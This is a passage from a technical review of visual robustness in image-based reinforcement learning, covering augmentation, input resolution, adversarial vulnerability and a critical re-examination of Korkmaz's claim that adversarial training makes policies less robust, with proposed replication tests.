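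DrQ, a related method from 2020, shifts training images by up to four pixels in each direction. Four pixels at the Atari network input correspond to ten rows or 7.6 columns of the raw screen. Because DrQ trains on these shifts, a policy that tolerates a small shift of the whole screen may not tolerate other changes. When Fang and colleagues tested DrQ-v2, a later version, under changing weather, blur and noise, its average return stayed below 70 out of a possible 1,000 on every task.

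The best augmentation varies by game. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared several in the 16 Procgen games. Cropping worked best in nine games, colour jitter in three, random filters in two, and flipping and rotation in one each. A study that picks each game's augmentation by test score gives the method that uses it an advantage unrelated to the network.

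Kirdwichai and colleagues measured how far the benefit extends to unfamiliar corruptions. They trained the same convolutional network with no corruption or with one of four types, then tested each policy on all of them. "Flying pixels" gives 10% of pixels random distances, "dropout" removes 20% of pixels in patches, and "vine" covers part of the view with a strip in 20% of frames. These are the percentages of obstacle courses completed:

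| Corruption in training | Clean | Flying pixels | Gaussian noise | Dropout | Vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 9.3 | 37.3 | 4.4 | 38.1 |
| Flying pixels | 91.1 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 13.4 | 46.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.0 | 66.3 | 86.3 | 17.3 | 41.4 |
| Dropout | 77.9 | 35.6 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 41.3 |
| Vine | 88.3 | 1.9 | 25.3 | 3.5 | 83.0 |

Training with flying pixels helped greatly against Gaussian noise, which also disturbs individual pixels, but much less against dropout. The policy trained with vines completed only 1.9% of courses with flying pixels, compared with 9.3% for the policy trained on clean images. That small difference could be due to chance variation between training runs, because the confidence intervals only cover repeated tests of fixed policies.

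Kirdwichai and colleagues' design can ignore parts of an image that are inconsistent with the rest. After training only on clean images, it completed 91.2% of courses with flying pixels and 47.6% with dropout. The plain network in the first row wasn't trained on corrupted images either, so the gap between the two is better evidence for the design than a comparison between policies trained with different augmentation would be.

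Augmentation may also have influenced the surgical-robot result. All of Han and colleagues' policies were trained with changes in brightness and colour, and eight of the 12 test changes were of this kind. This similar training may partly explain why the policies were similarly robust. A tester can reduce this problem by training every policy with the same augmentation and including some test changes that were not used in training. Augmentation should also be off during the test, as it was for *GenPA*, so that it doesn't add its own changes to the ones under study.

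### Reporting checklist

- The exact preprocessing code and library versions, including the order of steps, the resizing method and any rounding.
- The visual change, its strength and its point of application, with sample raw frames and network inputs.
- The processed difference over the scored episodes, including the share of decisions with no difference.
- Results of the zero-strength and black-screen controls.
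- The number of trained policies and episodes, how the seeds were matched, and any excluded episodes.
- Clean, changed and random-play scores for each game, with intervals and the result for every trained policy.
- Retraining scores, the training budget and the checks for failed training.
- All augmentation used in training, and which test changes it resembles.

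## Comparing policies trained at different resolutions

All eight tests in the grid used 84 × 84 images because changing the resolution also changes the network. A policy trained on larger images receives more detail, but each of its filters covers a smaller part of the scene, and it may have several times as many weights. Any of these differences could make it more or less robust than a policy trained on smaller images.

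### What else changes with the image size

A 3 × 3 filter spans 4.7% of the width of a 64-pixel image, but only 2.7% of the width of a 112-pixel one. By the end of the Impala network's second block, each value depends on a patch of the input 61 pixels wide, which is 95% of the smaller image's width and 54% of the larger one's. After the third and last block, the patch is 141 pixels wide. Trumpp and colleagues conclude that this covers the whole image even at 112 pixels, but it does so only for values near the centre of the grid. For a value in a corner, most of the patch lies outside the image, and the rest covers roughly two-thirds of the image's width and height.

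The number of weights grows because Impala flattens its last grid into one long list, and a projection layer connects every number in the list to 256 units. The three blocks shrink the width and height of an R × R image by a factor of 8, so with C channels in the last grid the projection layer has

$$\text{weights} = 256 \times C \times \left(\frac{R}{8}\right)^2$$

The basic network has 32 channels in its last grid. Researchers often multiply the number of filters in every layer by a width factor, and at width 2 there are 64 channels:

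$$R = 64:\quad 256 \times 64 \times 8^2 = 1{,}048{,}576$$

$$R = 112:\quad 256 \times 64 \times 14^2 = 3{,}211{,}264$$

Global average pooling avoids this growth by replacing each channel's grid with its average. The projection layer then receives 64 numbers at any resolution and needs only 16,384 weights. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) introduced this version of the network after a programming mistake removed most of the projection layer and the policy still played well.

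| Network at width 2 | Weights at 64 pixels | Weights at 112 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Impala, projection layer | 1.05 million | 3.21 million |
| Impala, whole network | 1.44 million | 3.60 million |
| Pooled, projection layer | 0.02 million | 0.02 million |
| Pooled, whole network | 0.41 million | 0.41 million |

Pooling also discards information about position, because averaging removes where in the picture a feature was. In the 2025 paper, pooling made the network less sensitive to shifts. Comparing the two networks at one resolution therefore does not isolate the effect of weight count either.

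A tester can separate the effect of detail from that of image size by training another policy on 48-pixel images enlarged to 96 pixels, with each pixel copied into a 2 × 2 block. This policy has the same network as one trained on true 96-pixel images, but receives no more detail than a 48-pixel policy. Apart from chance, any gap between the two 96-pixel policies is due to detail. Trumpp and colleagues' 2026 study did not include this control.

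### What the Procgen study found

For that study, Trumpp and colleagues used Procgen-HD, their version of Procgen with adjustable resolution. They trained policies with PPO on all 16 games at 48, 64, 80, 96 and 112 pixels, using both networks at widths 2, 3 and 4, with five seeds per game. In the main setting, each policy trained on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps, then played 2,500 test episodes on levels from the full range. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means the best possible play.

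Impala's best average test score was 0.527, at 80 pixels and width 4, and the pooled network's was 0.674, at 112 pixels and the same width. Impala gained little or nothing from more pixels and declined above 80, while the pooled network improved with resolution at every width. The pooled network's advantage over Impala was mostly on new levels. At width 4, the gap between the pooled network's training and test scores narrowed from about 0.30 at 48 pixels to 0.23 at 112.

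The pooled network's best score, 0.674, is 28% higher than Impala's, but this figure combines the effects of resolution and network design. Trumpp and colleagues also report that 0.674 is about 18% higher than the pooled network's score at 64 pixels and width 2, which puts that score at about 0.57. The pooled network therefore beat Impala's best result even at this lower resolution and width. The 18% gain reflects both higher resolution and doubled width.

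The learning rate may also have limited Impala's performance. The researchers adjusted it for width but do not describe adjusting it for resolution, although Impala's projection layer triples in size between 64 and 112 pixels.

Higher resolution helped most in games with small or distant objects. Dodgeball and Starpilot, where the player has to track small moving objects, improved greatly between 64 and 112 pixels, and Maze and Heist also benefited. Coinrun, Chaser and Jumper changed little, probably because 64 pixels already show their obstacles clearly. In Plunder, training did not work well at any resolution. *LapGym* (2023), a simulator for robot-assisted surgery, shows a similar split between tasks. Increasing the image width from 64 to 128 pixels raised the success rate from 40% to 100% in a task that required moving tissue to within 2 millimetres of a target, but did not help in a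 simple reaching task.

On Procgen's hard setting, where policies trained for 100 million steps, both networks did clearly better at 96 pixels than at 64. The pooled network improved in every game and Impala in most. In Starpilot, the pooled network kept improving up to 224 pixels. The gains were smaller in separate runs without the limit on training levels.

Trumpp and colleagues give the number of training levels in the hard setting as 500 in their description of the setup but as 1,000 in their results. Either figure could be the mistake, because Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 but the 2025 Impoola paper gives 1,000. The comparison between resolutions still holds if every policy was trained on the same levels, but the scores cannot safely be compared with those of other studies until the number is checked against the training configuration.

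### Inactive neurons and saliency

Trumpp and colleagues suspect that the projection layer, which grows with resolution, limits Impala's performance. As evidence, they counted dormant neurons, which produce almost no output. In the easy setting, the dormant share of Impala's neurons rose steadily with resolution, while the pooled network's stayed lower and more stable. The increase was concentrated in the first block, where residual connections let the signal bypass inactive layers. In the hard setting, however, the dormant share fell slightly as resolution rose, even though the projection layer grew just as much, so the layer's growth alone cannot explain the dormant neurons.

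In their modified versions of Impala, using 5 × 5 filters doubled the patch that each final value depends on, to 281 pixels, without changing the projection layer. This lowered scores at 64 pixels and gave no advantage over the ordinary network at 96. Reducing the projection layer from 256 units to 50 left the patch unchanged and raised test scores at both resolutions. The problem therefore seems to be the projection layer rather than the filters' coverage, although the smaller layer also helped with small images. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the connection between the convolutional layers and the rest of the network, and found that pooling matched or beat more complicated fixes.

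The researchers also measured saliency, meaning how strongly a slight change in each pixel affects the policy's output. In Starpilot, at width 2, they counted the pixels whose effect exceeded a tenth of a near-maximum value for the same frame. In the pooled network, these pixels covered about 28% of the picture at 64-pixel resolution and 18% at 112, concentrated around the player, enemies and projectiles. In Impala, the share on test levels stayed about the same.

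The saliency result does not establish that depending on less of the picture helps a policy handle a changed background, though it might. Because the researchers scaled each map to its own frame, the maps show where a policy is sensitive but not how sensitive it is. Two policies could have identical maps even if one reacted ten times as strongly to every pixel.

### Two opposite expectations about robustness

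The study measured how well policies played new levels. It did not recolour objects, add noise or attack the policies, and higher resolution could plausibly help or hurt robustness to such changes.

A higher resolution gives the policy more pixels of evidence about each object. A projectile 1/32 as wide as the image covers about 4 pixels at 64 × 64 and 12 at 112 × 112, so corrupting one pixel affects a quarter of the projectile at the lower resolution and a twelfth at the higher one.

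Shrinking a higher-resolution frame reduces some disturbances by averaging neighbouring pixels. Suppose a 64 × 64 input and a 112 × 112 input both come from a 448 × 448 frame by area resizing. Each pixel is the average of a 7 × 7 block in the smaller input and a 4 × 4 block in the larger one. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 28 levels in the original frame therefore falls to 4 levels in the smaller input and 7 in the larger. An attacker can also alter more colour values in the larger input, 37,632 compared with 12,288.

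The extra noise need not lower the high-resolution policy's performance, because its network could average neighbouring pixels and do at least as well as the low-resolution one. But training on clean images does little to encourage this averaging, so only an experiment can show whether it happens. Procgen-HD normally draws each image at its final size, so a tester would have to add the shrinking step and train the policies with it.

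No reinforcement-learning experiment seems to have trained policies at several image resolutions and then compared their robustness to visual changes. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) came close. Its racing policy drove worse with 32 × 32 images, and in separate tests, lighting changes and adversarial changes harmed the policy that used full-size images. The researchers apparently did not repeat those tests on the small-image policy.

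*Adversarial Policies* (2019) offers indirect evidence about resolution from simulated sumo wrestling, where an opponent moved its body in ways that confused the policy under attack. The opponent won much less often in matches between ants, where it controlled 15 of the values the policy observed, than in matches between humanoids, where it controlled 24. The different bodies may explain this gap, and the values were joint positions rather than pixels.

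*Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (2022) tested driving policies at four resolutions in a new town and new weather. The policies learned from an expert's driving, not by trial and error.

| Image size | Driving score | Red lights run per kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| 75 × 120 | 20.9 | 3.07 |
| 150 × 240 | 27.9 | 2.39 |
| 300 × 480 | 43.3 | 0.99 |
| 600 × 960 | 61.1 | 0.13 |

Policies trained on larger images clearly drove better in new conditions, but the low-resolution policies may have driven just as badly in familiar weather, because a distant traffic light almost disappears in a small image. The researchers report scores in familiar conditions only for the largest image size, so the table does not show whether higher resolution reduces the loss caused by the change in conditions.

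### Evidence from image recognition

There is no direct evidence from reinforcement learning. The best available evidence comes from image recognition and mainly concerns adversarial changes. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, shrank the same photographs to several sizes and attacked a range of networks at each size. At higher resolutions, the attacks needed a smaller average squared change per pixel to reach a given success rate, even against networks designed to be robust. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) found the same trend in one kind of network trained to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels.

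*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) gives a possible reason. For a small budget, the damage from FGSM is roughly the budget times the sum of the absolute gradients over all inputs. The paper proves that in many standard networks, before training, this sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Going from 64 to 112 pixels per side would therefore make the same budget about 1.75 times as harmful. In the paper's experiments, the dependence on image size persisted after training.

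The number of values an attacker can alter also matters, even when the image's detail stays the same. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) attacked 32 × 32 photographs either before or after enlarging them for a network that required larger images. The attack was harder before enlargement, when it could alter fewer values.

In other results, robustness improved with resolution over part of the range tested. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) found that adversarially trained networks best withstood attacks with a fixed per-pixel budget when tested at 256 or 288 pixels, above their training resolution. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that robustness generally fell as images grew, but was also worse at very small sizes for all but one attack.

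Overall, these results make it more likely that a high-resolution policy would be easier to attack at the network input. They provide little evidence about random noise or recoloured objects, and they don't show that shrinking the image is a reliable defence. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024) found that shrinking photographs weakened attacks computed at full size, but an attacker can avoid this weakening by computing the change on the shrunken image.

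### Giving a change the same strength at each resolution

Readers need the image size to interpret the strength of a shift or blur given in pixels. *SGMR* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, describes one test as a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 9 pixels, which is 14% of the width of a 64-pixel image but 8% of the width of a 112-pixel one. Shifts and blurs should therefore be a fixed fraction of the image's width. All five image sizes in the Procgen study are multiples of 16, so a shift of one-sixteenth of the width is always a whole number of pixels (3, 4, 5, 6 or 7).

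| Change | At 64 pixels | At 112 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by 1/16 of the width | 4 pixels | 7 pixels |
| Gaussian blur, 1/64 of the width | 1 pixel | 1.75 pixels |
| Independent noise from the same 448-pixel frame | 4 levels | 7 levels |
| Uniform brightening | 10 levels | 10 levels |
| Adversarial change, limit per pixel | 1 level | 1 level |
| Adversarial change, L2 limit with the same MSE | 1.5 | 2.625 |

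Matched shifts can still affect the networks differently. Impala's final grid has one cell for every 8 input pixels, so a shift of 4 pixels moves the picture by half a cell and a shift of 7 moves it by almost a whole cell. Testing several distances makes the result depend less on how any one shift lines up with the grid.

Noise can be matched in two ways. Adding it to a shared large frame represents the same camera noise reaching both policies. Averaging N pixels when downsampling divides independent noise by √N, although *Benchmarking the Quality of Diffusion-Weighted Images* (2011), a medical-imaging paper, warns that this is inexact when N is not a whole number. Adding 7 levels of noise to both network inputs tests how the networks handle equally noisy pixels. This second test is easier for the 112-pixel policy because each object covers about three times as many pixels, so their average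 is more reliable.

A per-pixel limit on adversarial changes can stay the same at both resolutions, but an L2 limit has to grow in proportion to the image's width to allow the same average squared change. With either limit, the attacker has more values to choose at the higher resolution. To remove that advantage, the tester can divide both images into a 16 × 16 grid and require the attack to change each colour channel by the same amount throughout a block. The attacker then controls 768 values in both images, although the blocks are 4 pixels wide in one and 7 in the other.

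## Checking the claim that adversarial training makes policies less robust

In a 2023 conference paper, Korkmaz concluded that adversarial training makes policies less robust than ordinary ones to simple changes such as brightening or rotating the picture. The policies were variants of DQN, trained with methods from 2020 and 2021, so the result may not apply to newer methods.

### Ordinary policies in five games

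Korkmaz first tested ordinary policies, trained with a refinement of DQN called double DQN, in BankHeist, James Bond, Pong, River Raid and Time Pilot. The adversarial changes came from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that makes the policy prefer a different action:

$$\min_{\hat{s}} \lVert \hat{s} - s \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_a Q(\hat{s},a) \neq \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

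Here s is the original image, ŝ is the altered one and Q is the network's estimate of future reward.

The alternatives were six fixed changes that require no knowledge of the policy: brightness and contrast, median blur, rotation, shifts, compression artifacts and a perspective transform. The perspective transform tilts the picture, moving its corners by at most one to three pixels, depending on the game. Korkmaz measured score loss as normalised impact and the size of each change as LPIPS, a learned image distance.

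| Game | Adversarial change: LPIPS | Impact | Perspective transform: LPIPS | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.066 | 0.982 | 0.040 | 0.998 |
| James Bond | 0.262 | 0.451 | 0.012 | 0.865 |
| Pong | 0.613 | 0.995 | 0.014 | 0.996 |
| River Raid | 0.271 | 0.928 | 0.042 | 0.968 |
| Time Pilot | 0.134 | 0.567 | 0.044 | 0.624 |

In Pong, the fixed and adversarial changes both lowered the score almost to the minimum of −21, although the adversarial change had 44 times the LPIPS distance. Across all six fixed changes and five games, the fixed change had a lower LPIPS distance than the adversarial change in 27 of 30 comparisons and at least as much impact in 24.

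This is good evidence that ordinary policies are brittle, but weaker evidence that the fixed changes are harder to see, because Korkmaz did not test people. The attack minimised pixel distance, not LPIPS, and may have raised LPIPS as a side effect.

The published figures also contain two apparent mistakes, neither of which affects the overall pattern. The LPIPS distance for rotation is 0.1020 ± 0.0115 in both Pong and Time Pilot, although the angles were 3 and 5 degrees. Time Pilot's rotation score of 3,150 would give an impact of about 0.67, but the stated impact is 0.581, which fits a score of 3,950.

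All the results are averages over ten runs. In the 2021 workshop version, *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies*, Korkmaz averaged over ten episodes, so the runs in the later version may also be episodes of a single trained policy. If so, the standard errors don't reflect variation between training runs.

### A comparison with nearly every score at the floor

Korkmaz compared ordinary and adversarially trained policies in only two of the games. One adversarially trained policy used the state-adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues. The other used RADIAL, which calculates upper and lower bounds on each action's estimated value for all images within the budget and penalises overlaps that could change the policy's choice. These are the impacts:

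| Change | BankHeist: state-adversarial | RADIAL | Ordinary | Pong: state-adversarial | RADIAL | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Compression artifacts | 0.960 | 1.0 | 0.984 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.962 |
| Perspective transform | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Median blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.0 |
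| Rotation | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Shift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.989 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Of the 36 impacts, 32 are above 0.95. The changes were so strong that nearly every policy failed, so most rows can't be used to rank the policies. The four lower impacts all belong to adversarially trained policies, and in each case the ordinary policy lost more. Korkmaz reused the settings from the first experiment without tuning them against adversarially trained policies, which may have favoured those policies. Even so, this table does not support the claim that adversarial training makes policies less robust.

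The clearest result is for blur in BankHeist, where the state-adversarial policy lost almost nothing. The blurred images therefore still contained what a policy needs to play well. If the ordinary policy received the same images, its loss of 0.983 was due to brittleness.

In Pong, the effect of the blur depends on whether it was applied to the raw frame or to the 84 × 84 input. The ball is two raw pixels wide and four high. A 3 × 3 median filter keeps a bright pixel only if at least five of the nine pixels in its window are bright, so on the raw frame it shortens the ball to 2 × 2. In an 84 × 84 input, the ball is only about one pixel wide and one and a half high, and the same filter would erase it or leave a faint trace. The ordinary policy's total loss could therefore mean either that the policy was brittle or that the filter had removed the ball from its input.

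### The brightness sweep

Korkmaz's stronger evidence comes from varying the strength of four changes: brightness, contrast, rotation and compression artifacts. For brightness increases from 3.1 to 20, the adversarially trained policy lost nearly its whole score, while the ordinary policy lost almost nothing. This test avoids the problem with the table because the changes were mild enough for the ordinary policy to handle.

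Korkmaz does not name the game or the adversarial training method behind this result. The 2021 version tested the same four changes and used only the state-adversarial method, so the later comparison probably used only that method too.

Brightening is also a good test because preprocessing barely affects it, so it matters little whether the shift was applied to the raw frame or the network input. It leaves the differences between objects and background intact unless bright pixels reach the maximum value. If the measurements are correct, the adversarially trained policy was brittle.

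The shifts for the ordinary policy must be on the 0 to 255 scale, since adding 3.1 on a 0 to 1 scale would push every pixel past white. If the adversarially trained policy received shifts on the same scale, they were about 3 to 20 times the largest perturbation used in its training, which was one grey level.

Zhang and colleagues' guarantees do not cover a change of three levels. In Pong, one version of their training guaranteed only that no change within the budget could alter any action in the test episodes. Tekgul and colleagues' attacks had already broken a state-adversarial Pong policy at about five levels.

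The small budget explains why the adversarially trained policy had no guarantee, but not why it did worse than an ordinary policy with no protection at all. Korkmaz's explanation involves spatial frequency. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, ranging from a uniform level at frequency zero to fine stripes at high frequencies. Korkmaz measured the energy at each frequency f as

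$$E(f) = \sum_{\max\{u,v\}=f} |F(u,v)|^2$$

where F(u, v) is the strength of the wave with vertical frequency u and horizontal frequency v. In River Raid, the Carlini–Wagner attack added energy at high frequencies. Uniform brightening changes only F(0, 0), the average brightness. Korkmaz argues that training against high-frequency changes makes a policy more vulnerable to changes at other frequencies.

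This would also fit the blur result in BankHeist, because blur mostly removes fine detail, which matters less to a policy that relies on broader patterns. But it would mean that adversarial training makes policies more vulnerable to some changes and less vulnerable to others, which is a narrower claim than a general loss of robustness. The frequency analysis in the 2023 paper also describes the altered images, not how the two kinds of policy respond to each frequency.

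Ordinary policies do not always tolerate brightening either. In James Bond, Korkmaz multiplied each pixel by 0.9 and added 20, which raises black to level 20 and level 100 to 110, and leaves level 200 unchanged. This change had an impact of 0.913 on the ordinary policy, at an LPIPS distance of only 0.011. The sweep might therefore have given different results in another game.

### When the change may erase the objects

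Korkmaz describes the fixed changes as visually imperceptible. The brightness and contrast setting for River Raid multiplies each pixel by 2.4 and subtracts 275:

$$2.4 \times 114 - 275 = -1.4, \qquad 2.4 \times 115 - 275 = 1$$

If the software clips values to the range 0 to 255, every level up to 114 becomes black and every level from 221 up becomes white. An object at level 90 on a background at level 64 would disappear. Turning 115 of the 256 grey levels black is perceptible in a picture that uses those levels, and the ordinary policy's impact of 0.951 may partly reflect lost information.

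The same published setting can produce three different tests, depending on whether the software clips pixel values, leaves them out of range, or wraps them around. Without clipping, black pixels become −275, a value the network never received in training. If the software stores the result in eight bits and lets it wrap around, they become 237, which is nearly white.

The Pong setting, which multiplies pixel values by 1.7 and adds 40, is less destructive. The brown background goes from about level 87 to 188, and the white ball goes from 236 to 255, where it is clipped. The contrast between them falls from about 149 levels to 67, but the ball remains visible, so the failures of all three Pong policies are better evidence of brittleness.

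### What the published description leaves open

Neither the conference text nor Korkmaz's preprint specifies the input size, whether the images were in colour, where the changes were applied, how out-of-range values were handled or which network LPIPS used. Both refer to a full version for further results. Anyone repeating the experiment needs that version and the code.

The two kinds of policy may also have differed in ways other than adversarial training. In BankHeist, Korkmaz's ordinary policy scored 13 after a shift, with an impact of 0.985, which implies a normal score of about 850 if the minimum was 0. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary DQN had a normal score of 1,308, so the two were probably different policies. Zhang and colleagues also trained their policies for 6 million frames and gave them single images instead of stacks of four. If Korkmaz's ordinary policy used stacks or trained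 for longer, either difference could have affected its robustness.

A mismatch in pixel scale could also explain the result. Zhang and colleagues scaled pixels to the range 0 to 1, whereas the Atari wrapper in Stable-Baselines3 outputs values from 0 to 255. If a tester added 3.1 directly to both kinds of input, the shift would be 3.1 grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale but equivalent to about 790 grey levels on the 0 to 1 scale. The first policy's performance would hardly change and the second's would probably collapse, as in the brightness sweep. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened, but saving one network input for each policy would show whether it did.

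### The case for a wider definition of robustness

Korkmaz's main argument is that the training budget is a poor definition of an imperceptible change, so the objection that the brightness shifts exceed that budget does not answer it. A limit of one grey level per pixel treats a uniform shift of ten levels as ten times too large, although the shift may not matter to a player. A policy can therefore be mathematically guaranteed to be robust within that limit and still fail when the screen gets slightly brighter.

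Zhang and colleagues motivated their method by natural measurement errors, such as a car's inaccurate GPS position, as well as by attacks, so it is fair to test their policies with changes that no attacker designed. Korkmaz is right that robustness within a pixel budget is too narrow a goal. The ordinary policies collapsed under small tilts and shifts, which supports this even without the disputed comparison.

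This argument does not show that adversarial training reduces robustness overall. It also requires a better measure of what people can see, and Korkmaz sets no numerical LPIPS threshold below which a change counts as imperceptible.

### Later work on the claim

The claim became broader in a workshop paper by Korkmaz (2024), *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe*. The paper reuses the 2023 results of varying brightness, contrast, rotation and compression, so it does not replicate them. It also brings in results from a 2022 paper, in which Korkmaz computed adversarial changes on ordinary policies and applied them to state-adversarial ones:

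| Game | Random noise | Change computed in the same game | Change computed in another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.0 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

These impacts show that an attacker can harm an adversarially trained policy without having access to it. Korkmaz's 2024 paper does not give the size of the changes. If the Pong policy was the version with guaranteed actions, a total loss would have required a change larger than one grey level. The table also has no column for ordinary policies under the same changes, so it can't show whether they are more or less robust than adversarially trained ones.

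In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Korkmaz also examined whether certified adversarial training stops policies from learning features that make them fragile. Other researchers working on adversarial training have cited the 2023 paper, including in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), but a citation neither confirms nor refutes the result.

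In early 2026, Korkmaz's web page still summarised the 2023 paper with the statement "Standard reinforcement learning is robust to imperceptible natural perturbations". The paper's results contradict this. In its first experiment, the fixed changes that Korkmaz called imperceptible had impacts of 0.578 to 1.0 on ordinary policies.

### A test that would decide the matter

Zhang and colleagues have released their code and trained policies as *SA DQN*, with ordinary and state-adversarial versions for Pong, BankHeist, Freeway and Road Runner. A tester could repeat the brightness sweep on these policies without training anything. The tester would shift brightness by whole grey levels, clip pixel values to the range 0 to 255 before scaling, and save the network inputs. If the ordinary policies kept their scores at shifts where the state-adversarial policies' scores collapsed, neither a scale mismatch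 nor differences in the training code could explain the result.

The next step would be to train about ten policies of each kind per game with the same code, input and number of frames. On the graphics card that Zhang and colleagues used, an ordinary policy took about 15 hours to train and the version with guarantees took about 50. Training ten of each for two games would take about 1,300 hours on one such card.

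The test should include policies adversarially trained with larger perturbation budgets, such as 3 and 10 grey levels. If these policies tolerate more brightening and match the ordinary ones, the original budget was too small. If they play well on clean images but still fail at shifts that the ordinary policies can handle, the adversarial training itself is the more likely cause.

A tester could check the frequency explanation by adding faint stripes of equal contrast, ranging in width from half the screen to one pixel. Korkmaz's account predicts that adversarially trained policies would do worse than ordinary ones with broad stripes and better with fine ones. If they did worse at every width, the broader claim would have much stronger support, though the blur result in BankHeist would still need explaining.
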